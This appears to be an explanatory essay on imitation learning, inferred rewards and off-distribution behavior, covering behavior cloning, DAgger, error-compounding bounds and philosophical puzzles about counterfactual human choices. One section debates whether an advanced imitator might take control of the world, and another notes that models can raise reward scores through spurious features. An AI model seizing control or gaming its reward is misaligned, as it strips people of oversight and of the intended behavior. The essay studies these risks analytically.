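# Imitating humans in situations no human has faced

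## Imitation, inferred rewards and the limits of the data

In imitation learning, engineers collect examples of behavior, such as someone driving a car or answering a question, and train an AI system to do the same. The demonstrator is the person, group or program whose behavior is recorded, and the imitator is the system that learns to predict and reproduce what the demonstrator would do. The approach suits skills that people have but cannot put into rules. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also begin as imitators, because they are first trained to predict text written mostly by people.

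An imitator has a definite target in situations where the demonstrator acted. But a working system also encounters situations that aren't in its records, and it still has to output something. A second family of methods tries to infer what people wanted and then trains the system to pursue that. Both families run out of data, but in different places.

### Behavior cloning

The plainest form of imitation is behavior cloning. It starts from *n* recorded pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took there. The imitator is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and gives out a probability for each available action. Such a function is a policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training changes $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to making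 this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss for each recorded action is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave that action. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. If the demonstrator acted differently at different times in the same situation, the loss is lowest for a policy that reproduces the proportions.

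For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. This makes next-token prediction a special case of behavior cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). After training a model on general text, developers use the same loss in supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training on example responses. The demonstrator doesn't have to be human. For *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues had a standard search algorithm solve Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and recorded 3,981 of its moves as demonstrations.

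### Reinforcement learning and inferred rewards

Reinforcement learning does without examples of the right action. The learner tries things, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy toward whatever brought in more of it. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, the discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the ways a run might go. A system trained in this way is a reward optimizer.

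Imitation and reward optimization update a policy in similar ways. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) derive the update rule of REINFORCE, one of the oldest reward-optimization algorithms. REINFORCE runs the policy, adds up the reward from the whole run, and changes the parameters to make each action in that run more probable, in proportion to the total. Behavior cloning makes a similar change, but it raises the probability of the demonstrator's actions and weights them all equally. An imitator therefore gets no information about whether an action worked, while a reward optimizer gets information about what a person would have done only if the reward includes it.

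In Go or chess, the rules supply the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a considerate driver or a helpful answer, so engineers estimate a reward from people, called an inferred reward. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, takes demonstrations and searches for a reward that would make the demonstrated behavior optimal. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after studying an expert's routes. A behavior cloner may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but this doesn't help it at intersections the expert never visited. A system that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can apply it on streets the expert never drove.

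With language models it is more common to show people two responses and ask which is better. The usual assumption, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set it out, is that the probability of preferring response $y_2$ to $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_2) - r(y_1))}}$$

A one-point lead means people pick the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time. Training fits a reward model, a network that outputs *r*, to thousands of such choices. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the language model against it. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning on examples pushes the model, token by token, toward one specific response, whereas preference training scores whole responses and so teaches the model what a better response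 looks like and which responses to avoid.

Developers now use these methods in sequence. In Lambert's outline of current practice, supervised fine-tuning comes first, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer. A commercial chatbot is therefore trained first to imitate and then through one or more stages of reward optimization, so comparing the two kinds of learner often means comparing two stages of one model's training.

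### Where the data stop

Suppose a driving system learns from records of a careful motorist at a single crossing. The motorist drives on when the light is green and stops when it is red. The records contain no example of a power cut leaving the light dark. The policies "drive only on green" and "stop only on red" both fit these records perfectly, but at a dark light a car following the first would stop and a car following the second would drive straight through.

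Training cannot distinguish between them. If both policies give the recorded action a probability of 0.99, their losses are equal, at about 0.01, because the loss is computed only from the records and no record concerns C. Adding a million more records of green and red lights would not change this.

Testing the trained system on records that engineers held back, the usual check, does not help either, because those records also come from A and B. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two processes behave identically in the observed region and differently outside it, any test that uses only samples from the observed region will be right no more than half the time for at least one of them. The theorem covers training loss, held-out loss and cross-validation (repeated testing on withheld portions of the data). If the processes differ very slightly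 in the observed region, more data does help, but detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many samples.

Lin and colleagues found such a tie in a real training set. They fine-tuned language models on a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to make 24. The instructions always said that jacks, queens and kings count as 10, so "use the values in the instructions" and "picture cards are worth 10" had the same loss. When the instructions changed the value to 5 or 7, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell to near zero. When the researchers kept the new instructions but graded its answers by the old values, its success rate closely followed its rate on ordinary training-style problems, so it had learned that picture cards are worth 10. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model trained on the same demonstrations, kept some of its accuracy under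 the new values, so something other than the demonstrations was already affecting which rule it learned. Varying the values during training greatly improved accuracy on values the models had not seen.

That remedy means recording something closer to C. Without it, even a guarantee of good imitation is of little use in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Rohatgi and colleagues restate one such guarantee, that if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, then with enough data its output becomes as good as the demonstrator's by any bounded measure of quality. But this refers to average quality over situations drawn from the same source as the demonstrations, so a situation that never arises there has zero weight.

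Training data can leave a model's behavior almost as undetermined in rare situations as in absent ones. This matters because a modern language model has arguably read a little of everything, so hardly any text is strictly impossible under its training data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) address both cases in *Position*. To study absent situations, they trained small networks on strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, then supplied openings that break the pattern, such as *abaa*. The networks still completed these with equal numbers of the two letters 43.7 percent of the time. Networks given extra helpful or extra misleading examples reached the same minimal test loss but completed the broken openings very differently. For rare situations, the researchers used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They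 proved that, given a model that can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, another model can be arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence and still lack that ability for sufficiently long prompts.

Researchers call situations unlike the training data off-distribution, including those with zero probability in the training distribution, and they call what a learner does in them extrapolation. The training data are consistent with more than one behavior in these situations, so the learner's inductive bias, a preference built into it, determines which one it follows.

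### The same gap in a reward

When a system infers a reward instead of imitating actions, the gap in the data is in how to score a new situation rather than how to act in it. In the crossing example, two candidate rewards might both subtract one point for stopping. The "green rule" also subtracts ten points for entering without a green light, while the "red rule" subtracts ten points for entering against a red light.

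| Situation | In the records? | Green rule: drive / stop | Red rule: drive / stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: green light | Yes | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 |
| B: red light | Yes | −10 / −1 | −10 / −1 |
| C: dark light | No | −10 / −1 | 0 / −1 |

Both rewards fit everything the motorist did, and would fit any set of human comparisons that covered only A and B. In C, the green rule ranks stopping above driving, and the red rule does the reverse. A reward optimizer will act on whichever ranking it happened to end up with.

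Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends, assuming unlimited data. If the demonstrator behaves optimally, the reward in states it never visits is nearly unconstrained. The data rule out little more than rewards high enough that the demonstrator would have gone there to collect them. This ambiguity is often harmless while the system stays in the setting where the data came from, because all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same behaviour. Once the reachable situations are very different, this is no longer guaranteed, and whether inferred rewards carry over in practice has to be tested by experiment.

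An inferred reward may cover cases that imitation can't, including ones in which nobody has ever acted, because people can judge behavior in situations they haven't faced. A person who has never met a dark traffic light can still say which of two drivers handled one better. Skalse and colleagues show that, in an idealized case where people compare every possible stretch of behavior, the comparisons leave open only the rewards for events that cannot happen. No real dataset comes close to that. Optimizing a reward can also lead a system into unfamiliar situations, because training pushes it toward whatever scores highest, including places where the score is high by mistake.

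Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the scores can diverge there. For each of three tasks, at each of three network sizes, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. On familiar data, models that differed only in their seeds were about equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each model then scored 16 new candidate summaries. Two reward models whose initial training had used different seeds gave their highest scores to different summaries more than half the time. Near-ties among similar summaries must account for some of this disagreement, but they do not so easily explain two other findings. A reward model's top-scoring summary scored markedly worse with models from other initial training runs than with models from the same run, and agreement fell further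 once reinforcement learning had changed what the language model wrote.

These networks were small by present standards, but the problem remains. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the rewards used on language models as underspecified, so a model can raise its score through any feature that happens to accompany the behavior people wanted. Developers have responded with rubrics, which explicitly list the properties to score. But a rubric's writer must know beforehand which properties will matter, and this is hard for a situation nobody foresaw.

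### Four kinds of novelty

One dataset lacks examples of dark traffic lights, but a few weeks of extra recording would fill that gap. Other gaps are harder to fill, and the reasons vary.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new combination of familiar things. Lin and colleagues trained models on Sokoban puzzles with one box on a six-by-six grid, then tested them on puzzles with two boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. People can solve the larger puzzles, and anyone can grade this kind of extrapolation by checking whether the boxes reached their targets.

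An unprecedented event is one that a human could face but none has. For example, a radio telescope might pick up a message clearly sent by another civilization, and a government might ask its AI system whether to reply. A person in that position would do something, but no record shows what. There is no sharp line between unprecedented events and new combinations, since almost any event breaks down into familiar parts, but in a case like this, past behavior gives little indication of how people would weigh those parts.

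An AI can also be in situations that no human can be in. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists several: losing all memory when a conversation ends, running as many instances at once, and facing retirement in favor of a later model. It acknowledges that no predecessors have left guidance on these questions. The difference can affect ordinary work. Unlike a human clerk who bends a rule for one customer, an instance of Claude that does so may be one of thousands answering similar requests in the same way.

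Finally, some tasks are beyond any human's ability. Go programs have been stronger than every human player for years, and no archive of human games contains play at their level. A human can still demonstrate a move, but it would be weaker than the program's. A flawless imitator of the best human would play that weaker move too, and nobody wants the system to stop at the demonstrator's level.

A single case can belong to more than one kind, as when thousands of instances of one model divide up a problem that no human could solve. In every case, we need to explain what determines the model's behavior when it has no example to copy, how closely that behavior resembles human judgment, and whether an imitator or a reward optimizer does worse.

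## Is there a fact about what a human would do?

People who want an imitator to cope with new situations often say it should do what a human would do. This is a reasonable instruction for the dark traffic light, because power cuts happen and anyone could watch how people behave at a crossing. But no human has ever responded to a message from another civilization. The question of what a human would do then may have one answer, several or none, and if it has none, no amount of data about people will help an imitator get it right.

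### What the phrase leaves out

Suppose a government has to decide whether to reply to a message from extraterrestrials. An astronomer and a general might disagree, and so might two astronomers, so "a human" has to mean a particular person. That person's answer may also depend on what they know, such as how far away the senders live, and on whether they decide within an hour or after a year of committee discussion. A person told that silence would waste humanity's only chance of contact may choose differently from one told that a reply would reveal Earth's position.

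That last effect is easy to produce in a laboratory. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment in which students chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. In this group, 72 percent chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die for certain under the first program, while the second carried a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first program.

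Paul Slovic and other psychologists concluded from results like this that people often construct a preference at the moment of choice instead of looking up one they already had. Some of their best evidence comes from gambling. People who choose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize will often ask a higher price to sell the second bet. If they were consulting a stored ranking, their choices and prices should agree. Some preferences, such as water over bleach, don't have to be constructed. Construction matters most when a choice is unfamiliar, which is also when an imitator has no records to go on.

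### When "would" has no answer

Sentences about what would happen if something were the case are called counterfactuals, and philosophers have argued for decades about what makes them true. The most popular theory comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who developed it around 1970. It uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have gone, and ranks them by their similarity to the actual world. Writing $A > C$ for "if *A* were the case, *C* would be the case", the simplified rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) is:

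$$A > C \text{ is true if and only if } C \text{ holds in all the closest worlds where } A \text{ holds}$$

"If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match in an ordinary room, because in the worlds that are most like ours except that I strike it, there is still oxygen and the match still works.

But worlds can be similar in different respects. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. The claim that Caesar would have used the atom bomb sounds right in a conversation about his brutality, while the claim that he would have used catapults sounds right in one about his choice of weapons. The astronomer example raises a milder version of this problem, because someone has to decide whether she keeps her current beliefs about alien life or has the ones she would have formed by the time a detection was confirmed.

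Even with the respects of similarity fixed, there can be ties. Take a fair coin that nobody ever flips. The worlds where someone flips it and gets heads are as close as the worlds where it comes up tails. Lewis allowed ties, so on his version "it would have landed heads" is false, because heads does not come up in all the closest worlds, and "it would have landed tails" is false for the same reason. Stalnaker wanted to keep a principle known as conditional excluded middle:

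$$(A > C) \lor (A > \neg C)$$

This requires that either *C* would happen or it wouldn't. He therefore assumed a single closest world, and accepted that sometimes nothing determines which world that is. In such cases the sentence about heads is neither true nor false, although "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is still true.

If the astronomer's decision is like the coin, Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about how to describe it, but neither can give an imitator a single action to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people consider how likely the unflipped coin was to land heads, they naturally answer 50 percent. This is a problem for theories on which "would" requires certainty, since they make the chance zero. The 50 percent answer suggests that an imitator would do better to aim at a probability, which can be definite even when the outcome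 is not.

### A better-informed human

Another way to narrow the question is to ask what someone would choose if she knew the facts and had thought carefully. Philosophers have studied this idea at length, mostly as a theory of what is good for a person. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 trace it from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to Peter Railton in 1986. Suppose a man reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. Drinking it isn't good for him, even though he wants to. Full-information accounts explain this by the fact that he wouldn't want to if he knew what was in the glass.

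But a fully informed person has different needs from an ordinary one. She already knows when every film starts, so she doesn't want to look up the times, even though her ordinary self should. Railton and others therefore asked what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want, as if giving advice. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal, that powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster.

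Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many informed selves, and they may give conflicting advice. Choosing the informed self of one day is arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their preferences against each other.

Sobel also held that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may make her unfit to judge another. The advisor would have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a changed point of view is unlike living it, and the procedure might drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, having known so much more, she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would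 be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised different objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review. Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to mind that it hurts them. Her advisor needs that empathy to understand the situation fully, but she may then not care what the advisor wants, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because a chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it. Rosati also doubted that the advisor could exist. To appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness, the advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own with which to prefer either.

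Norlin thought Rosati had shown that the advisor is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. Her arguments also apply only to *full* information, so they might not affect an account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

An imitator should probably use the modest account, which handles the bleach case. It helps less with the message case, because the astronomer could learn everything humans know about the signal and still be torn. What she ends up wanting may depend on which arguments she hears first. Somebody also has to decide what counts as thinking well. The astronomer may be torn about that too, and leaving the decision to her improved self would make the definition circular.

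Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an AI's method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough to use, whereas a philosopher's definition of a person's good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Their example, inspired by a proposal of Nick Bostrom's, is a parliament of simulated versions of one person who have developed along different paths, and who vote and trade with each other. This deals with the conflicting advice and removes the need for amnesia, but the worry about being better off dead remains. Someone also has to choose the members. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane, choosing members at random might give insane versions of her control of the parliament.

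### Precedents that point both ways

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the person's values rather than her knowledge. A situation is underdefined when people's existing values and habits do not determine what they would choose.

The American secession crisis of 1860–61 is a clear example. When Southern states began to leave the Union, the Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had established whether the president could act to prevent it. James Buchanan, in his last months in office, concluded that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to stop it. Abraham Lincoln, his successor from March 1861, claimed war powers and used them to stop it. Each could present his position as an extension of the same precedents.

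If an imitator had been trained in 1859 on everything American presidents had ever done and told to act as a president would, its records would have supported either course, because the question had never come up. There may always have been a definite fact about what each of these two politicians would do, given their different politics, but those records would not have settled what a president would do.

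One person's values can also fail to settle a question. If engineers could copy dying people's brains into computers, but only with altered personalities, those people would have to decide how much change they would accept to avoid dying. Few people have ever faced that decision, so they would have to work out an answer, and a great deal would depend on it.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) explains why this happens with an example much like the crossing one. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child who learns the word "happy" from cases like that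 could end up with any of several concepts. Two people with slightly different concepts might agree on 99.9 percent of questions and not notice the difference until someone asked them to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians, who want to maximize well-being, religious believers, and people who live by strict rules all agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But their principles lead to completely different worlds when followed to extremes, and the best outcome by one can be an abomination by another. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, one toward Richmond and another toward Warm Springs. Passengers who have only ridden the shared stretch have no reason to find out which line they are on.

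In the crossing example, the motorist knew what to do at a dark light, but the car hadn't learned it. If Alexander is right, in extreme cases the demonstrator doesn't know what to do either. He writes that his own principle amounts to following all the lines at once, so where they diverge, every choice seems repugnant to him. He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our own conception of it, and that others can do whatever is actually right. That helps someone asking what *should* happen, but it doesn't tell an imitator what a human *would* do, since people often act wrongly.

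This problem is limited, because most new situations are not extreme, and the moral views that Alexander describes will agree about nearly all of them. When people's principles do give different answers, they might delay, ask others or back out instead of following one principle to the end, and an imitator could copy that. One reader replied to Alexander that he could give no good answer to dilemmas that are repugnant on both sides, and that the sensible thing was to steer the world away from them.

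### Would a human take over the world?

One dispute about AI safety depends partly on whether people's past behavior predicts what they would do in an extreme case. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a very advanced AI trained purely to imitate humans would be unlikely to cause human extinction. They do consider long-term planners dangerous, including reinforcement learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible.

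Their main argument is short. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a poor imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it probably won't do this. (Most of the paper answers a different worry, that hidden goals could develop inside an imitator.)

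In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter accepted the conclusion but disputed the argument. The commenter wrote that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to. There are therefore no data on what people would do with that ability, and some of them might plausibly use it to rule everyone else. The commenter instead expected imitators to be safe because they would probably not become that powerful. This is less reassuring, since almost any AI is safe if it is weak enough.

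A little probability shows why the objection has force:

$$P(\text{takes control}) = P(\text{able to}) \times P(\text{takes control} \mid \text{able to})$$

The first factor on the right has been zero throughout history, so the left-hand side has been zero whatever the second factor is. Our records would be the same whether one person in a thousand or half of all people would take control given the chance. For an AI that had the ability, only the second factor would matter.

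Another forum member defended the paper, arguing that very few people pursue the kind of power that could lead to world control, because extra wealth matters less the more they have. Someone who received $10 million would have little desire to risk it for $10 trillion, and would do better to put it into an index fund. People also gain power gradually, and a good imitator would share both habits. The member added that people want power in large part to be admired, and extinction would leave nobody to admire them.

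The critic granted that an imitator would probably share people's caution about large risks, but replied that gradual progress reflects what people can do more than what they want. The critic would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted $10 trillion that they could have without the broad consent of others. The critic was also fairly confident that most people would not choose extinction, but insisted that this was an extrapolation that thousands of years of history did not directly support.

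While answering a different argument, Cohen and Hutter point out that even the most thorough human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the language of a paper, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure of success. The critic could answer that people writing papers don't have the option of taking over the world. But they do have smaller chances to gain power at other people's expense, and their choices there are some evidence about the second factor. The evidence is mixed, because most people pass up most such chances, while many rulers who already had great power sought more. Rulers are not a random sample of humanity, though, since people who want power are more likely to get it.

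The objection seriously weakens the claim about control, but it weakens the claim about extinction much less. Letting everyone die means letting one's own family and friends die, which almost everyone tries to prevent in almost every recorded circumstance, so it is reasonable to expect people to do the same in a new situation. There is no comparable evidence that people would turn down power. The argument therefore gives good grounds to expect that an imitator that stayed faithful to people would not choose extinction, but only poor grounds to think it wouldn't take control.

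The "if" is important because the paper assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well, and this assumption has to cover the case where the imitator holds total power. Its training data contains no examples of that situation, just as the car's contained no examples of a dark light.

### A range of answers

The best reply to all these doubts is that an imitator doesn't need a single answer. It can aim at the range of things that people might do, with a probability for each. Behavior cloning already does this in familiar situations. For a new situation *s*, the target could be

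$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(a \mid s)$$

Each *i* is one version of the question, which specifies a person, what they know, how long they have to think, and how the case is described. The term $p_i(a \mid s)$ is the chance that this person would take action *a*, and the weights $w_i$, which add up to 1, set how much each version counts.

Much of the indeterminacy came from details the question left open, so fixing them removes it. A person deciding is a physical process, much like a coin toss, so once the details are fixed it makes sense to suppose that each outcome has a definite chance, even if nobody can predict which will occur. A person whose principles conflict, or who would have to make up a preference on the spot, still ends up doing something.

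The target also rules out many actions, whatever the weights. If every version of the person has at most a one-in-a-million chance of taking some action, so does any weighted average of them. People at a dark crossing might stop, creep forward or drive straight through, but hardly anyone would park in the middle and go to sleep. This is the strongest form of Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction, since it holds for any mixture of people who would nearly all refuse.

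Where the versions disagree, though, the target depends on the weights. If one group would answer the aliens with a probability of 90 percent and another with 10 percent, the target can be anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

An imitator that samples from the range anew for each decision may act in a way that no one in the range would. Suppose an imitator of American presidents in 1861 picked Buchanan or Lincoln at random each morning, with equal odds. It might call out troops on Monday and send them home on Tuesday, which neither man would have done. To avoid this, it would have to pick one person at the start and keep to that person's decisions, which requires modeling whole people and not just the share who take each action.

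Rare responses are a further difficulty. If one human response in 1,000 to some kind of case would be disastrous, an imitator that faithfully sampled responses in 1,000 independent cases would produce at least one disaster with a probability of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. Developers would have good reason to exclude the rare responses, but they would then be judging which human responses are acceptable, and they would need a basis other than imitation for that judgment.

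What a human would do also depends on how much weight each person gets. The weighting could count everyone alive equally, or only the citizens of one country, or experts, or people who had taken a month to think. For a language model, it depends in practice on who happened to write a lot of text and whom the developer hired to write examples. A worldwide sample might vote to answer the message while a panel of astronomers voted to stay silent, and no record of human behavior determines which group the imitator should copy.

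## How small errors lead an imitator into unfamiliar situations

The unfamiliar situations described so far come from outside the system, such as a power cut or a signal from space. An imitator can also create them through its own small mistakes. If it makes a mistake the demonstrator never made, it ends up somewhere the demonstrator never was, and its records contain no example of how to get back. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away, a process engineers call compounding error.

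In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to copy a planning program that played the video game Super Mario Bros. almost perfectly. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recorded play never showed Mario standing right next to one. The controller often got him stuck in that unfamiliar position. Recording more of the program's play didn't help, because the program never got stuck.

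### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In situations the demonstrator visits, the imitator picks a different action with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step. The chance that it slips at least once during the task is then at most $T\epsilon$. Until the first slip, it is in the same situations as the demonstrator and pays the same costs. After the slip, its training guarantees nothing, so the worst case is an extra cost of 1 on every step that remains, or at most $T$ in total. Multiplying the chance of a slip by its greatest possible cost gives

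$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, an imitator that recovers from each slip immediately spends an average of 0.1 steps off course, while one that never recovers spends about 5. The formula's upper limit is 10, but a slip comes halfway through on average, when only half the steps are left. Over 1,000 steps, the first imitator averages 1 step off course and the second about 370.

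This is a worst case, but Ross and Bagnell found tasks where the cost does grow with the square of the length, so no better guarantee holds for every task. Engineers measure the error rate $\epsilon$ when they test an imitator on held-out demonstrations, so either of the two imitators above could score 99.9 percent on that test.

### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train an imitator on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it act, and they record the situations it gets into, including the bad ones. The demonstrator says what to do in each of those situations, and the engineers add the answers to the dataset, retrain the imitator on all the data, and repeat. In early rounds the demonstrator can take some of the actions, so that a poor imitator doesn't spend all its time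 in situations a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15.

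They also proved that DAgger can reduce the extra cost to roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver could get the kart back to the middle of the track in a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one wrong action wrecks the kart for good, and then the guarantee is no better than before.

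### When the quadratic penalty disappears

For over a decade, researchers took the $T^2$ result to mean that learning from recordings alone was fundamentally worse than asking the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often wrong. They studied behavior cloning with the usual negative log-likelihood loss and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. If the imitator's network can represent the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator's shortfall in total reward is at most

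$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent, and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task appears only through $R$. If each step can earn up to 1 point, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

If a candidate policy would depart from the demonstrator at some point in one run out of ten, fifty recorded runs will expose it with a probability of more than 99 percent, whether each run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The imitator's chance of departing from the demonstrator at any point during a run therefore depends on the number of recorded runs, not their length. In the older formula, $\epsilon$ shrinks as runs get longer, because each run contains more examples of the same policy.

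The argument assumes that one policy covers every step, as in a language model. If the imitator must learn a separate policy for each step, the number of candidate policies multiplies and the $T^2$ growth returns. It can also return when the demonstrator acts partly at random, as most people do. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with the square of the task's length, even if the imitator can ask the demonstrator.

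Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, they did worse as the sequences got longer, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex network. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) had already warned that common research benchmarks are easy in this respect. With enough data, a network that can represent the demonstrator can drive $\epsilon$ to zero, leaving no slips to compound. The racing kart was probably not such an easy case, since its controller was a linear function of a tiny image and could hardly have reproduced a person's steering.

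Asking the demonstrator can still help when the correct action is complicated but repairing a wrong one is simple. DAgger lets the learner get the action wrong and learn the repair, instead of having to learn the complicated action as in behavior cloning. This may be part of why DAgger still works on language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix bugs in real software by copying a larger model. Their 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3 percent of the problems in a standard test set with DAgger and 22.9 percent with plain imitation. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 29.8 and 23.4 percent.

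They also measured how far the smaller student's choices departed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. Under plain imitation, this gap, measured as KL divergence, fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.13 as training went on. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

### When errors grow exponentially

Foster and colleagues' argument is based on counting the runs in which the imitator and demonstrator disagree at even one step. This makes sense for words or chess moves, which either match or don't. But an imitator of continuous actions, such as steering angles, will be slightly off at almost every step, if only by a hundredth of a degree. Every run then counts as a disagreement, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

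Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that an imitator's error can grow far faster than quadratically with the number of steps, $T$. They constructed tasks in which the imitator's error when it acts is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times its error on the demonstrations, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The systems in these tasks are stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away whether the system is left alone or controlled by the demonstrator.

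The proof uses two machines that the learner has too little data to tell apart. Each has an expert controller that keeps it steady, but the controller for one machine makes the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but would copy neither expert well. Any imitator that copies well will therefore amplify its own errors on at least one of the machines, as long as its actions vary smoothly with the situation and any randomness in them is the same everywhere. The result doesn't depend on how the imitator learned, so it also applies to systems that infer a reward from the demonstrations, provided they never interact with the machine.

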